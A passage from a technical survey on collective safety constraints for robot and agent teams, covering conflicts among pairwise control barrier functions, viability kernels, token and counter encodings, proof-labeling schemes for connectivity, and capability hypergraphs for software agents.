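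Some density controllers limit only this expected number, as in the eight-region example in *Safe Markov Chains for Density Control of ON/OFF Agents with Observed Transitions* (2016). *Probabilistic and Distributed Control of a Large-Scale Swarm of Autonomous Agents* (2014) instead calculates how many agents are needed to bring the final distribution within a chosen error of its target with a chosen probability.

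For a team of given size, the planner can aim below the cap. Fu and Dubey (2026), in *Policy Synthesis for Finite Populations of MDP Agents*, calculate the margin from Cantelli's inequality, which bounds the probability that a random quantity exceeds its mean m by a given amount. If σ is its standard deviation, the probability of exceeding a cap β is at most δ whenever

β − m ≥ σ√((1 − δ)/δ).

For δ = 1%, the margin is 9.95 standard deviations. This is much more than independent agents need:

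| Agents | Risk of exceeding 20% when aiming at 20% | Highest safe aim, independent agents | Highest safe aim, Cantelli |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 44% | 12.3% | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 48% | 17.2% | 10.4% |
| 10,000 | 49% | 19.1% | 16.3% |

The last two columns show the largest planned share that keeps the risk at or below 1%. Cantelli's inequality is stricter because it uses only the mean and the variance, but for the same reason it still applies when the agents are not independent. In Fu and Dubey's model, each agent reacts to the current distribution of the team, so a chance surplus in one place affects everyone's next move. They track these fluctuations with the recursion

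Σ_(t+1) = AΣ_tAᵀ + Λ/n,

where Σ_t is the covariance matrix of the shares in the different places at time t. The matrix A describes how the existing fluctuations carry over to the next step, and Λ/n is the new randomness from the agents' individual moves. The recursion is approximate, so a strict guarantee also needs bounds on its errors.

The guarantee applies to each time step separately. If the risk is 1% at each of 50 steps, the union bound guarantees only that the risk over the whole run is at most 50%. If a central computer can count the agents in the zone and stop the next one at the entrance, the counting barrier described earlier enforces the cap without this sampling error.

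## Conflicts between pairwise barriers when three or more agents meet

Minimum separation is a pairwise property, but a moving team must also be able to maintain that separation in the future. Whether it can may depend on three or more robots together.

### The viability kernel

The viability kernel of a safe set is the set of configurations from which some choice of control inputs keeps the team safe forever. It leaves out every configuration that is safe now but cannot stay safe, such as the earlier pair of robots that were far enough apart but closing too fast to stop in time.

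*Compositions of Multiple Control Barrier Functions Under Input Constraints* (Breeden and Panagou, 2022) calls any part of the safe set that the system can always stay inside, given suitable inputs, a "viability domain". The kernel is the largest viability domain. The paper notes that the known methods for computing such sets require a lot of computation even for linear systems. Ten robots in the plane have 40 position and velocity components, so a grid with only ten values for each component would have 10^40 points.

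For two robots, the braking barrier gives a viability domain, because they can always brake in time if h ≥ 0. The viability kernel is larger, since the robots may also be able to swerve. With three or more robots, the set of configurations in which every pair has h ≥ 0 is not a viability domain, even though it is defined by pairwise constraints.

### Three robots in a line

Wu, Ghoreishi and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Ontology-Compiled Control Barrier Functions for Heterogeneous Robot Teams* with an example in which two robots approach a third from opposite sides. Each robot can accelerate at up to 1 m/s² along each axis and must stay at least 0.5 m from the others. The middle robot is at rest. The outer two are each 0.53 m from it, 3 cm more than the minimum, and approach it at 0.3 m/s.

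If the middle robot backed away from one outer robot while that robot braked, the pair would need only 2.25 cm, so all three pairwise barriers are positive. But the middle robot cannot back away from both outer robots. With γ = 1, the barrier condition requires the closing speed of each gap to fall by 1.73 m/s every second. Any acceleration of the middle robot reduces one closing speed and increases the other by the same amount, so the outer robots would need to brake at a combined 3.46 m/s², but they can manage only 2. When both barriers are zero, the middle robot would have to accelerate fully in both directions at once.

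No other controller can prevent the violation either. Even at full braking, each outer robot travels 4.5 cm in the 0.3 seconds it takes to stop. The two are then at most 97 cm apart along the line, so if the middle robot is still between them, one of them is within 48.5 cm of it in that direction. Two robots can gain at most 9 cm of sideways separation in 0.3 seconds, so the middle robot and the nearer outer robot are still less than 49.4 cm apart. If the middle robot instead passes one of the others, the two come within 9 cm of each other.

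The proof by Wu and colleagues holds for any acceleration limit and any required distance, as long as the robots approach slowly enough. At higher speeds, the robots take longer to stop and may have time to swerve.

This configuration shows that the kernel fails the projection test. Any two of the three robots could escape if the third were far away, so each pair's states also occur in the kernel. For three robots, the kernel therefore has arity three, although the safe set has arity two.

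### Longer chains

One response is to design every barrier as if the robots could brake at only a fraction θ of their true acceleration limit a. A pair whose gap closes at speed c must then keep a spare gap of c²/(4θa) instead of c²/(4a). With θ = ½, the middle robot can use half of its braking for each neighbour, so the conflict in the three-robot example no longer occurs.

Wu and colleagues show that the problem returns in longer chains. In a line of m robots where every gap closes at speed c, the two ends approach each other at (m − 1)c. Only the end robots can slow this approach, at a combined rate of at most 2a. The chain therefore shortens by at least (m − 1)²c²/(4a) before the ends stop approaching, which is (m − 1)c²/(4a) per gap. The barriers are positive whenever the spare gaps are above c²/(4θa), so if m − 1 is greater than 1/θ, they allow some spare gaps that are too small for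 the chain to stop within them.

Chains of more than 1 + 1/θ robots thus have configurations in which every barrier is positive but a violation is unavoidable:

| Share of braking ability assumed | Spare gap at a closing speed of 1 m/s, with a = 1 m/s² | Shortest chain with an unavoidable violation |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.25 m | 3 robots |
| 50% | 0.5 m | 4 robots |
| 25% | 1 m | 6 robots |
| 10% | 2.5 m | 12 robots |

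So no fixed reduction works for teams of every size. For a known number n of robots on a straight rail, θ = 1/(n − 1) is enough. Each gap then needs at most 2a/(n − 1) of relative braking, so the n − 1 gaps together need no more than the 2a that the end robots can supply. But the required spare gap grows with the number of robots. With ten robots, each gap would need 2.25 m to spare at a closing speed of 1 m/s, nine times as much as for a pair alone.

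The same chain shows that the kernel's arity grows with the number of robots. Suppose n robots have a spare gap between (n − 2)c²/(4a) and (n − 1)c²/(4a), and c is small. The whole chain cannot avoid a violation, but any n − 1 of the robots could if the remaining robot were far away. Without an end robot, the chain is short enough to stop, and without an inner robot, it has a wide gap in the middle. By the projection test, the viability kernel of minimum separation for n robots has arity n.

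### Which constraints conflict

When a single robot's quadratic program has no solution, there are always a few constraints that cannot all be satisfied together. This follows from Helly's theorem: a finite collection of three or more convex sets in the plane has a common point if every three of them do.

For four sets, the proof starts by choosing four points, each in a different three of the sets. If one of the points lies in the triangle formed by the others, then the one set that might not contain it contains all three corners. That set is convex, so it contains the whole triangle, and the point is in all four sets. Otherwise, the points can be joined in two pairs so that the connecting segments cross. One segment lies in two of the sets because they contain both its ends, and the other segment lies in the remaining two for the same reason, so the crossing point is in all four. For a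 larger collection, we can replace two sets by their intersection and repeat the argument.

A robot in the plane chooses an acceleration with two components. Its actuator limits allow a convex set of accelerations, and its share of each barrier constraint allows a half-plane, which is also convex. If no acceleration is in all of these sets, some three of them have no point in common. The three sets come from either the actuator limits and two barrier constraints, or three barrier constraints.

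In the three-robot line, two barrier constraints are enough to cause a conflict. When three neighbours approach a robot from directions 120° apart, it may take all three constraints. Suppose each constraint requires the robot to accelerate away from one neighbour at 0.3 m/s² or more. The robot can satisfy any two by accelerating at 0.6 m/s² towards the third neighbour, but it cannot satisfy all three, because the components of its acceleration away from the three neighbours always add up to zero.

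Each constraint involves the robot and one neighbour, so the requirement that every robot's program has a solution at this moment is a conjunction of conditions on at most four robots each. For drones that choose an acceleration in three dimensions, Helly's theorem gives a limit of four constraints, and therefore five drones, per condition. A central computer that chooses the inputs of n planar robots together works in 2n dimensions, where a conflict may involve up to 2n + 1 constraints. In the chain, for example, a conflict may require the constraints on every gap.

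A team without a conflict now may still be unable to avoid a violation later. Suppose three robots share a rail, again with a required distance of 0.5 m, an acceleration limit of 1 m/s² and γ = 1. The middle robot is at rest, and the outer two are each 4.9 m away and approach it at 3 m/s. The constraints with the middle robot would let the outer robots speed up slightly. The constraint between the outer robots requires each to brake at 0.98 m/s², which they can do, so every program has a solution. But even at full braking, each outer robot travels 4.5 m before it stops. That leaves the two 0.8 m apart, and they must be at least 1 m apart for the middle robot to keep 0.5 m from both.

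In this example, the conflict appears as the gaps close. Wu and colleagues prove that, in continuous time, a barrier can become negative only after a conflict. Their proof assumes that no barrier overestimates a robot's braking ability, that every barrier is positive when its constraint first applies, and that each robot uses its program's solution whenever there is one. The theorem identifies the cause of a failure, but the violation may already be unavoidable when the conflict appears.

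### Conflicts in a simulated warehouse

Wu and colleagues measured how often this happens in a simulated warehouse. Their filter, OntoCBF, gets its constraints from an ontology, a machine-readable catalogue of robot types, payloads and safety rules. It solves one quadratic program for each robot. When a program has no solution, the robot takes the input that best balances staying near its planned input with limiting the violations.

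The basic version had a 12 m by 12 m floor with two drones, four ground robots carrying payloads, two patrolling rovers and four people. The people walked at up to 0.8 m/s and ignored the robots. Robots had to stay at least 0.3 m from one another and 0.5 m from people. Drones had to stay at least 1 m from people, and hazardous payloads at least 2 m from people. Each scenario had 100 episodes of 40 seconds, and an episode counted as a failure if any distance ever fell below its required minimum.

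| Scenario | Robots | Episodes with a violation, filter alone | With a learned task policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team the filter was designed for | 8 | 22% | 12% |
| New robot types | 8 | 20% | 11% |
| New payload type | 8 | 22% | 12% |
| New combinations of robot and payload | 8 | 40% | 26% |
| Four copies of the original floor | 32 | 70% | 65% |

Every episode without a filter contained a violation. With the filter, violations occurred in an average of 5.6 to 47.9 of the 800 time steps, and the median deepest intrusion was 10–17% of the required distance.

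In all 466 violations that Wu and colleagues examined, a robot involved in the violated constraint had been in conflict within the second before the violation began. They left out the new payload type because its runs were identical to the original ones. By the same measure, conflicts preceded only 1.9–3.3% of ordinary robot time steps, so this is very unlikely to be a coincidence. Every robot could always meet each constraint with a nonnegative barrier on its own.

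The experiment is weaker evidence about conflicts among robots alone, because almost none of the violations were between two robots. Most conflicts arose when people closed in on a drone or a robot with a hazardous payload, and when a person ignores the robots, the robots must do all the braking. The 70% figure for 32 robots also mostly reflects the larger number of encounters. If the original floor has a 22% failure rate, four independent copies of it would have at least one failure in about 63% of episodes.

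A more cautious filter reduces conflicts, but the robots make fewer deliveries. In separate tests with the original team, lowering γ from 5 to 1 reduced the share of episodes with a violation from 24% to 14% and deliveries per robot from 2.02 to 1.76. Treating every payload as hazardous reduced violations from 22% to 16% of episodes, but the robots completed 66% as many ordinary deliveries.

The learned policy in the last column chooses the planned inputs before the filter corrects them. Wu and colleagues trained it only with the original team, penalising it whenever a program had no solution. The rate of these failures fell by 18–41% across the scenarios, and deliveries changed little. So a planner can learn to avoid many conflicts, but there is no proof that it avoids all of them from any particular set of configurations.

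### A shared evasive manoeuvre

Aeroplanes pose a further difficulty because they cannot stop. *Composition of Safety Constraints For Fixed-Wing Collision Avoidance Amidst Limited Communications* (Squires, Pierpaoli and colleagues, 2019) therefore builds each barrier from an evasive manoeuvre. The barrier is the smallest safety margin two aircraft would ever have if both followed the manoeuvre from now on. The aircraft do not have to follow it, since the safety filter can choose any input that meets the barrier condition.

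Pairwise barriers can conflict when they assume different manoeuvres for different pairs. In an example by Squires and colleagues, the minimum separation is 0.5 units and the tightest turn at minimum speed has a radius of 1 unit. Aircraft 1 flies east, and aircraft 2 and 3 fly west towards it, side by side, one slightly north and the other slightly south of its path. The barrier for aircraft 1 and 2 assumes that both turn right, while the barrier for aircraft 1 and 3 assumes that both turn left. Both barriers are zero, so aircraft 1 must turn as sharply as possible in both directions. Climbing or descending might still prevent a collision, but at equal altitudes small differences in height do not change these barriers, so changing height does not help satisfy the constraints.

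The conflict can be removed by giving each aircraft one manoeuvre that all of its barriers use. The manoeuvre can differ between aircraft, so one could turn left while another flies straight on. Each barrier is a minimum over the future in which the aircraft follow their manoeuvres. Following them for a moment removes only the beginning of that future, so no barrier decreases. The manoeuvres therefore satisfy all the constraints at once, and the safety filter has a solution whenever every barrier is nonnegative. The proof requires Lipschitz continuous manoeuvres and differentiable barriers. Guaranteeing a solution when a barrier is slightly negative requires further conditions.

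Having all three aircraft turn left does not resolve their conflict. Aircraft 1 and 2 would pass within 0.06 units of each other, so their barrier under this manoeuvre is negative and the configuration lies outside the protected set. If the aircraft start inside the protected set, the controller keeps them from reaching this configuration.

If each aircraft's manoeuvre depends only on its own state, each barrier involves only two aircraft. The protected set is then defined by pairwise constraints and is a viability domain for a team of any size. It is an inner approximation of the viability kernel, and the chosen manoeuvre determines how much of the kernel it leaves out.

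Squires and colleagues also prove that each aircraft can solve its own program without knowing the others' planned inputs, although it still needs to know their states. It assumes that the others follow their manoeuvres. Suppose this would leave a surplus S in a pair's barrier condition, so that

S = h' + α(h) ≥ 0.

Each of the two aircraft may then deviate from its own manoeuvre by an amount that uses up at most S/2, so the condition still holds if both deviate. A solution always exists, because both programs are satisfied when neither aircraft deviates.

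They tested the method on 20 simulated aircraft that started on a circle with a radius of 200 m and flew towards the opposite side. The aircraft flew at 15–25 m/s, could turn at up to 13 degrees per second and had to stay at least 5 m apart. All 190 pairs maintained this separation, both with a turning manoeuvre and with one in which each aircraft flies straight at a slightly different speed. For the straight manoeuvre, the aircraft had to start 25° off their direct course, because aiming at the centre would have put them outside the protected set. The simulations used a simplified flight model that assumes small bank and pitch angles.

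For robots that can stop, the shared manoeuvre could be braking to a halt. Each outer robot in the three-robot line then needs a spare gap of 4.5 cm, the distance it actually needs to stop. The method is stricter than necessary when only two robots meet. If a robot approaches a stationary one at 1 m/s, the shared manoeuvre requires 0.5 m to spare, while the braking barrier requires only 0.25 m because it is calculated with the second robot backing away. Full braking ends abruptly when the robot stops, so a controller that relies on the theorem would need a smoother version of the manoeuvre.

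### Testing and designing barriers together

Designers can also check for conflicts directly with a linear program, which determines whether any input satisfies all the barrier constraints at a given configuration. This works because the constraints are linear in the inputs there. Wu and colleagues ran this test on the 78,837 configurations that the original warehouse team visited. A joint solution existed at 94.4% of them, but every robot's separate program had a solution at only 92.4%. The difference comes from dividing the constraints between robots in advance.

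They illustrate this with two drones and a person in a line. The first drone moves towards the second, which is at rest between the first drone and the person. The second drone must accelerate away from the person at 0.3 m/s² or more, but its half of the constraint between the drones requires at least 0.5 m/s² towards the person. If the first drone did more of the braking, both could satisfy the original constraints.

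Such a test is exact for the configuration to which it is applied. According to Wu and colleagues, Sah and Keshavan (2026) have developed an exact pointwise test for mixed teams. But passing the test at several configurations proves nothing about the configurations between them, and, as the rail example shows, a team can pass when a violation is already unavoidable. Guaranteeing future safety requires a whole set of configurations in which the constraints always have a joint solution.

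Breeden and Panagou construct such sets. In one of their examples, a conflict arises with only one robot and two walls, which meet at an angle of about 106°. The robot can accelerate at up to 1 m/s² along each axis and heads straight toward the corner at 1 m/s. Barriers designed separately for the two walls allow this speed until the robot is 0.29 m from the corner. The robot could then avoid one wall by braking and swerving left, or the other by braking and swerving right, but it cannot swerve both ways at once, and it needs 0.5 m to stop, which is more than the distance left.

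Breeden and Panagou solve this by designing each barrier as if the robot had smaller acceleration limits than it does, which leaves spare acceleration for satisfying both constraints at once. In the example, the new barriers let the robot move at 1 m/s only until it is 0.60 m from the corner, slightly farther out than the 0.5 m it needs. They prove that this works at every safe configuration where all the barrier conditions hold, provided that the barriers never interfere. Two barriers interfere if the changes in input that improve them fastest point more than 90° apart.

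Pairwise separation does not meet this condition. If two neighbours are more than 90° apart as seen from the robot between them, the barriers for the two pairs interfere. Three robots that move freely in the plane can always reach such an arrangement, so the theorem does not apply to them.

Breeden and Panagou give an iterative algorithm for barriers that interfere. It searches for configurations on the boundaries of several barriers where no input satisfies all the conditions, then adds a new barrier to exclude them. If the process ends with a nonempty set, that set is a viability domain, and a safety filter that can relax its rates of approach to the boundaries always has a solution there. The algorithm is not guaranteed to finish in general, and the resulting set may be much smaller than the kernel. In their simulation, a rotating body had to keep an instrument from pointing in either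 of two directions, and the algorithm stopped after adding two barriers. This was a single body with three rotational degrees of freedom, and searching for conflicts in a large team would take much more work.

### Learned graph barriers

Researchers can train a neural network to produce a barrier from a robot's whole neighbourhood instead of designing a function for each pair. The network treats nearby robots as points in a graph and takes their relative states as input. Its output can depend on how the neighbours are arranged, so it can distinguish a robot with one neighbour approaching from a robot caught between two. Wu and colleagues report that such barriers work in teams of any size and that recent versions also cover mixed teams.

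Training can test the barrier condition only at sampled configurations. A low failure rate there suggests that the condition holds at similar configurations, but does not prove that it holds everywhere in a set. Breeden and Panagou reviewed methods for finding several barriers at once and noted in 2022 that the learning approaches could give only probabilistic guarantees.

The kernel of an n-robot team has arity n, so checking a fixed number of neighbours is also not enough to recognise every configuration outside it. If a chain of robots is longer than their sensing range and they do not pass information along it, each robot may see a group that could still stop in time, even though the whole chain cannot.

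## Adding shared variables to make collective constraints locally checkable

If the robots in a long chain passed information along it, each could tell whether the whole chain can still stop. Sharing information this way can turn any collective constraint into pairwise ones.

### One variable that makes any constraint pairwise

Take any safe set S and add a variable z whose possible values are the safe configurations themselves. For each agent i, require

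x_i = z_i,

where z_i is agent i's entry in z. Each of these n constraints involves one agent and z. If x is safe, z = x satisfies them all. Conversely, if some z satisfies them all, then x equals z and is therefore safe. So x is safe exactly when a suitable z exists, whatever the arity of S.

Researchers who study constraint solvers call z a hidden variable. Bacchus and van Beek, in *On the Conversion between Non-Binary and Binary Constraint Satisfaction Problems*, report that the idea goes back to the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce. Their version adds a hidden variable for each constraint. For example, a constraint that excludes one of the eight states of three switches gets a variable with seven values, one for each allowed state, and three pairwise constraints. The solver needs extra storage for every combination the constraint allows. Bacchus and van Beek found that the original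 form is more efficient for most problems, but the pairwise form can be faster by orders of magnitude when constraints allow few combinations. If z records which robots are in the aisle, it needs 176 values for ten robots and a cap of three, and about 1.9 × 10^13 for 100 robots and a cap of ten.

Dechter (1990) showed in *On the Expressiveness of Networks with Hidden Variables* that if every variable is on/off, adding hidden variables cannot make a property pairwise if it wasn't already. This also follows from the majority test, because a set of on/off configurations that passes the test still passes after we drop the hidden variables.

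Dechter's construction represents a set of m safe configurations with (m − 2)/(v − 2) hidden variables, each with v possible values, where v is at least three. Even parity of three switches has four safe configurations, so it needs one four-valued hidden variable or two three-valued ones.

In a running system, z requires a coordinating mechanism to choose its value, ensure that the value is a safe configuration and send it to every agent. Suppose the aisle is full and robot 7 is to replace robot 2. If robot 7 reads the new value and enters while robot 2 is still inside, relying on the old value, the aisle holds one robot too many. The arity results in the earlier sections concern systems whose agents share no such data.

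### Tokens and running counts

Some properties require less added state. For "at most k robots in the zone", we can create k tokens, numbered 1 to k, and let a robot be in the zone only while it holds one. Each robot's state includes its token number, or 0 if it has none. The constraints are that a robot in the zone has a nonzero number and that no two robots have the same nonzero number. Each constraint involves at most two robots, and together they enforce the cap because there are only k nonzero numbers.

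A running count puts the robots in a fixed order instead. Robot i stores a count c_i between 0 and k that satisfies

c_i ≥ c_(i−1) + b_i,

where b_i is 1 if robot i is in the zone and 0 otherwise, and c_0 = 0. By the end of the chain, c_n is at least the number of robots in the zone. Since c_n cannot exceed k, the cap holds. Each inequality involves only two consecutive robots.

This is the sequential counter that Sinz, in *Towards an Optimal CNF Encoding of Boolean Cardinality Constraints*, designed for SAT solvers, programs that search for on/off values satisfying a list of logical conditions. Sinz writes each count as k on/off variables. Some of the conditions then join three on/off variables, but these still belong to only two robots. For 100 robots and a cap of ten, the methods compare as follows:

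| Method | Added variables | Constraints | Most robots in one constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct list | none | about 1.4 × 10^14 | 11 |
| One hidden variable | 1, with about 1.9 × 10^13 values | 100 | 1 |
| Numbered tokens | 100, with 11 values each | 5,050 | 2 |
| Running count | 100, with 11 values each | 100 | 2 |
| Running count in on/off variables | 990 | 2,069 | 2 |

Adding variables can reduce the number of conditions even when a rule is already pairwise. "At most one of 100" takes 4,950 conditions when written directly, but only 296 with Sinz's counter. In *Near-Optimal Encodings of Cardinality Constraints*, Krapivin, Przybocki and Subercaseaux reduce the number for n variables to 2n + 2√(2n) plus a smaller term. For 100 variables, the first two terms come to about 228.

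The counter uses an inequality, so a count may be too high but never too low, and many settings of the counts fit the same positions. An empty zone, for example, allows about 4.7 × 10^13 settings of the 100 counts. Wynn (2018), in *A comparison of encodings for cardinality constraints in a SAT solver*, warns that such multiple solutions might slow a solver and develops variants with fewer of them.

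This slack is useful for robots because it lets them hold spare places. Robot i holds c_i − c_(i−1) places, and any it is not using are spares. The running count is therefore a form of token system in which neighbours in the chain can check the total. Chargers could similarly use running totals to check that their tradable budgets add up to at most the supply limit.

### Keeping tokens and counts correct

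At the start, no two robots may hold the same token, and the counts must satisfy all the inequalities. If the zone is empty, every count can start at zero.

A robot that gives away its token must be outside the zone and must delete its copy before the recipient adds one. The transfer involves only two robots, but the robot that needs to enter must first find another robot that can give up a token.

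With the running count, a robot that wants to enter may need a spare place from farther along the chain. Its request travels until it reaches a robot with a spare, or the last robot if c_n is below k. The counts then rise one at a time back along the chain, and the robot enters only after its own count has risen. All the inequalities hold at every step. In a team of 100, the request may travel across 99 links.

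Arranging the robots in a tree shortens the path along which counts are passed. *Introduction to local certification* (Feuilloley, 2019) describes a scheme in which each node stores the count for its own branch. This count must equal the node's own contribution plus its children's counts. If each robot has at most two children, 100 robots can fit within six steps of the root. But each check then involves up to three robots, a parent and its two children, rather than just a pair.

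Errors affect the two constructions differently. Suppose robot 3 sends token 7 to robot 8 but keeps a copy because of a software fault. Both can now enter, so 11 robots may be inside, each with a token that looks valid. Robots 3 and 8 can detect the duplicate only if they compare token numbers. To prevent this, every robot could compare its token with those of the robots inside before it enters. If the tokens had no numbers, this comparison would not detect the duplicate.

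Losing a token is safe but lowers the cap to nine. Replacing it is risky because the original may still be in a delayed message or with a robot that is out of contact.

A stale running count is dangerous when it is too low. Suppose robot 42 grants its spare place to robot 41, whose count then rises from 6 to 7. If robot 42 still uses the old value of 6, it may take the same place itself. Robot 42 must therefore treat the place as taken as soon as it grants the request, even if its reply to robot 41 is lost.

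Neither construction stops a robot that misreports its position. A robot in the aisle that reports that it is outside needs no token, and its count looks correct to its neighbours. The neighbours can detect the false report only if they observe the robot directly or have a sensor at the entrance.

### A spanning tree that neighbours can check

For connectivity, the added variables can describe a spanning tree. In *Proof labeling schemes*, Korman, Kutten and Peleg define such a scheme as a pair of algorithms, one that assigns labels to the nodes of a network and one that uses the labels to verify a global property. Each node reads only its own data and its neighbours' labels, then accepts or rejects. Some labelling must make every node accept if the property holds, and at least one node must reject under every labelling if it fails.

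In the scheme for spanning trees, each robot stores the name of the root, the name of its parent and its distance from the root, counted in links. The robots check that:

1. neighbours have the same root name;
2. a robot with distance 0 is the root it names;
3. every other robot is within range of its parent, whose distance is one less.

The distance drops by one at each step along the parent links from any robot, so the path cannot loop and must end at a robot with distance 0. In a connected network, all robots have the same root value, so all paths end at that root and the parent links form a spanning tree.

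The distances are essential. Feuilloley shows that without labels, no local check can accept every line of nodes and reject every ring, because each node in a ring has the same view as some node in a line. This argument applies the reasoning of the projection test to what each node can see.

The proof above assumes that the network is connected, but that is the property the warehouse robots need to verify. If the team splits and each part builds a tree with its own root, every check still passes. *Local Certification of Vertex and Edge Connectivity* (2026) uses the scheme to certify a separate tree in each part of a disconnected network.

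Fixing the root in advance solves the problem. Suppose every robot knows that only robot 1 may have distance 0. In any part of the team disconnected from robot 1, the robot with the smallest distance cannot have a parent with a smaller distance, so it rejects. The team is therefore connected exactly when some assignment of labels passes every check. For any two robots i and j, the condition is that if j is i's parent, they are within radio range and j's distance is one less than i's. Adding labels thus makes connectivity pairwise, although it has arity n when expressed in positions alone.

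For 100 robots, the parent and the distance take seven bits each. Feuilloley also describes a universal scheme that works for any property of a connected network. Every node stores a description of the whole network, and neighbours check that their copies agree and match their own local views. This replaces the coordinator's single hidden variable with a copy for every robot. For 100 robots, listing which pairs are linked takes 4,950 bits per copy.

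### Changing the tree before a link breaks

The checks detect a split but do not prevent it. Suppose five robots stand 12 m apart in a corridor with a radio range of 15 m, and each robot's parent is the one before it. If robot 3 drives back to robot 2, robot 4 loses contact with its parent and fails its check. Robot 4 might then take robot 5 as its new parent, but robot 5's parent is robot 4, so their distances, counted in links, would rise without end. Limiting the distance to four links, the longest path in a team of five, prevents this endless rise. Robots 1 to 3 still pass all their checks, and robot 4 can't reach them by radio to raise an alarm.

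To prevent the split, the robots can keep a barrier on each tree link and change the tree before they drop a link. This is easier if the third check only requires the parent's number to be smaller. The numbers still fall along every path, so loops remain impossible. A robot can then switch its parent to any robot in range with a smaller number, and the robots below it in the tree need no update. It can also lower its number at any time, as long as it stays above its parent's. Before raising its number, it may need its children to raise theirs.

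Relabelling allows the rearrangement that a fixed tree ruled out earlier. Robots 1, 2 and 3 stand at 0, 6 and 12 m, and robot 2 needs to move to 24 m. Robot 1 is the root and has number 0.

| Step | Robot 2: parent and number | Robot 3: parent and number |
|---|---|---|
| Start | robot 1, number 1 | robot 2, number 2 |
| Robot 3 switches parent | robot 1, number 1 | robot 1, number 2 |
| Robot 3 lowers its number | robot 1, number 1 | robot 1, number 1 |
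| Robot 2 raises its number | robot 1, number 2 | robot 1, number 1 |
| Robot 2 switches parent | robot 3, number 2 | robot 1, number 1 |

The labels describe a valid tree at every step, and robot 2 can now drive past robot 3 without breaking a tree link. These changes involve only robots near the altered links, whereas algebraic connectivity depends on the whole network.

Replacing the root takes more work. *Silent MST approximation for tiny memory* (2019) lists the changes for a tree that also stores the size of each branch: the old root points to the new one, the new root deletes its parent pointer, and both recalculate their branch sizes. In the warehouse, every robot would also have to learn the new root's name, and some numbers would have to change.

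### False labels and false verdicts

If every robot checks honestly and knows which robots are in range, false labels cannot hide a split, because the proof for a fixed root applies to any labels. False labels can still cause false alarms in a connected team.

Garncarek, Jurdziński and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Local Verification using Proofs with(out) Errors*, reduce this problem for three properties, including the absence of cycles. They assume that an adversary has changed at most i labels within 2i + 1 links of each node. Each node examines the labels in that neighbourhood and accepts if changing at most i of them would make every node within 2i links pass the ordinary check. They also prove that seeing only i links away is not enough. To tolerate one false label, a node must see three links away, so a check in the middle of a chain involves seven nodes instead of three. The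 method assumes a connected network, so robots could not use it to detect a split without further work.

A stale label can briefly hide a split. If robot 4 still uses its parent's last message after the parent moves out of range, robot 4 accepts until that message expires.

A robot that gives a false verdict is more dangerous. In the corridor, if robot 4 falsely reports that its parent is in range, robot 5 also accepts and no robot raises the alarm. *Error-Sensitive Proof-Labeling Schemes* (2017) studies schemes in which the number of rejecting nodes grows in proportion to the number of nodes whose data need correcting. The spanning-tree scheme has this property if each node lists all its neighbours in the tree, but not if it stores only its parent. If the robots stored these lists, robot 3 would also notice that robot 4 was missing.

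### Barriers for the physical state and the update rule together

Let z now stand for all the tokens, counts or labels. The configuration x changes continuously, while z stays constant between updates and then jumps. The barrier must therefore be a function h(x, z), and a safety proof needs four conditions:

1. If h(x, z) ≥ 0, then x is physically safe.
2. h(x, z) ≥ 0 at the start.
3. Between updates, the control inputs satisfy h' ≥ −α(h) with z held constant.
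4. If h(x, z) ≥ 0 before an update, it is still nonnegative afterwards.

The third condition keeps h nonnegative until the next update, and the fourth keeps it nonnegative through the update, so the team stays safe as long as only finitely many updates happen in any finite time. The usual barrier theorem covers only the third condition.

The fourth condition can restrict when a robot may give away a token. Suppose a robot is 0.2 m outside the aisle, moving towards it at 1 m/s, and can brake at 1 m/s². It needs 0.5 m to stop, so if it gives away its token now, it will enter the aisle without one. The update rule must therefore check the robot's braking distance as well as its position.

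Communication delays matter in the same way. If two robots can each move at 1 m/s and a change of parent takes half a second to confirm, the robots may be 1 m farther apart when it takes effect. With a range of 15 m, a robot must therefore be within 14 m of its new parent when the change begins.

The fourth condition must also cover every communication fault that the designer wants the team to tolerate. Token transfers need the same precautions against lost and repeated messages as budget transfers. These precautions are needed even if the tokens are numbered, because a recipient could pass a token on and then add it again when a duplicate of the original message arrives.

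For robots that set their speed directly, stopping and refusing all updates is always safe under the token rule. But if ten robots that never need the aisle hold all ten tokens, no other robot can enter, even when the aisle is empty.

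## Combinations of capabilities and information among software agents

A robot's token has the same effect whatever the other robots hold, but the tools, permissions and data of software agents can become dangerous in combination. For example, if one agent can read a confidential file and another can post on a public website, they can publish the file together, though neither could alone. The state of such an agent is the set of capabilities it holds.

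### Capability hypergraphs

Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, describes such a team by its capabilities and a list of rules. If a team has all of a rule's premises, it gains the rule's results. This structure is a directed hypergraph, in which the points are capabilities and each rule is an arrow that can start from several points at once.

The closure of a set of capabilities is everything that the rules can produce from it, including the set itself. An algorithm computes it as follows:

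1. Give each rule a counter equal to its number of premises.
2. For each capability in the set, subtract one from the counter of every rule that has it as a premise.
3. When a counter reaches zero, add the rule's results to the set and repeat step 2 for any that are new.
4. Stop when there is nothing new to process.

The algorithm counts each premise at most once, so its running time is proportional to the size of the rule list.

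Some capabilities are forbidden, and a set of capabilities is unsafe if its closure contains one of them. A minimal unsafe set is an unsafe set that becomes safe when any one capability is removed. Adding capabilities never shrinks the closure, so a set is unsafe exactly when it contains a minimal unsafe set.

For example, a company might have three agents. Agent 1 can copy an encrypted backup of the customer records, agent 2 has the decryption key, and agent 3 can upload files to a public website. The forbidden capability is publishing readable records, and the only rule that produces it has three premises: the backup, the key and the upload permission.

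| Agents together | Rule's counter | What they can do | Safe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1 | read the records inside the company | yes |
| 1 and 3 | 1 | publish an unreadable file | yes |
| 2 and 3 | 1 | publish a key without the file it opens | yes |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0 | publish readable records | no |

Each pair of agents is safe with its capabilities when the third agent holds nothing. Any set of pairwise constraints that permits these three safe configurations also permits the full team, which is unsafe. The property therefore can't be written as a conjunction of pairwise constraints, and it has arity three.

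The number of premises in a rule does not determine the arity. We could split the three-premise rule into one rule where the backup and the key give readable records, and another where readable records and the upload permission give publication. Each rule would then have only two premises, but publication would still require all three agents.

### How many agents a check must cover

When agents combine capabilities, the minimal violations are the minimal unsafe coalitions. An agent with no capabilities is idle, so if every agent is allowed to have none, the arity is the number of agents in the largest minimal unsafe coalition the team can form.

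A minimal unsafe set of r capabilities gives a coalition of at most r agents, and of exactly r if each capability can belong to a different agent. If the same agent always holds both the backup and the key, the example has arity two.

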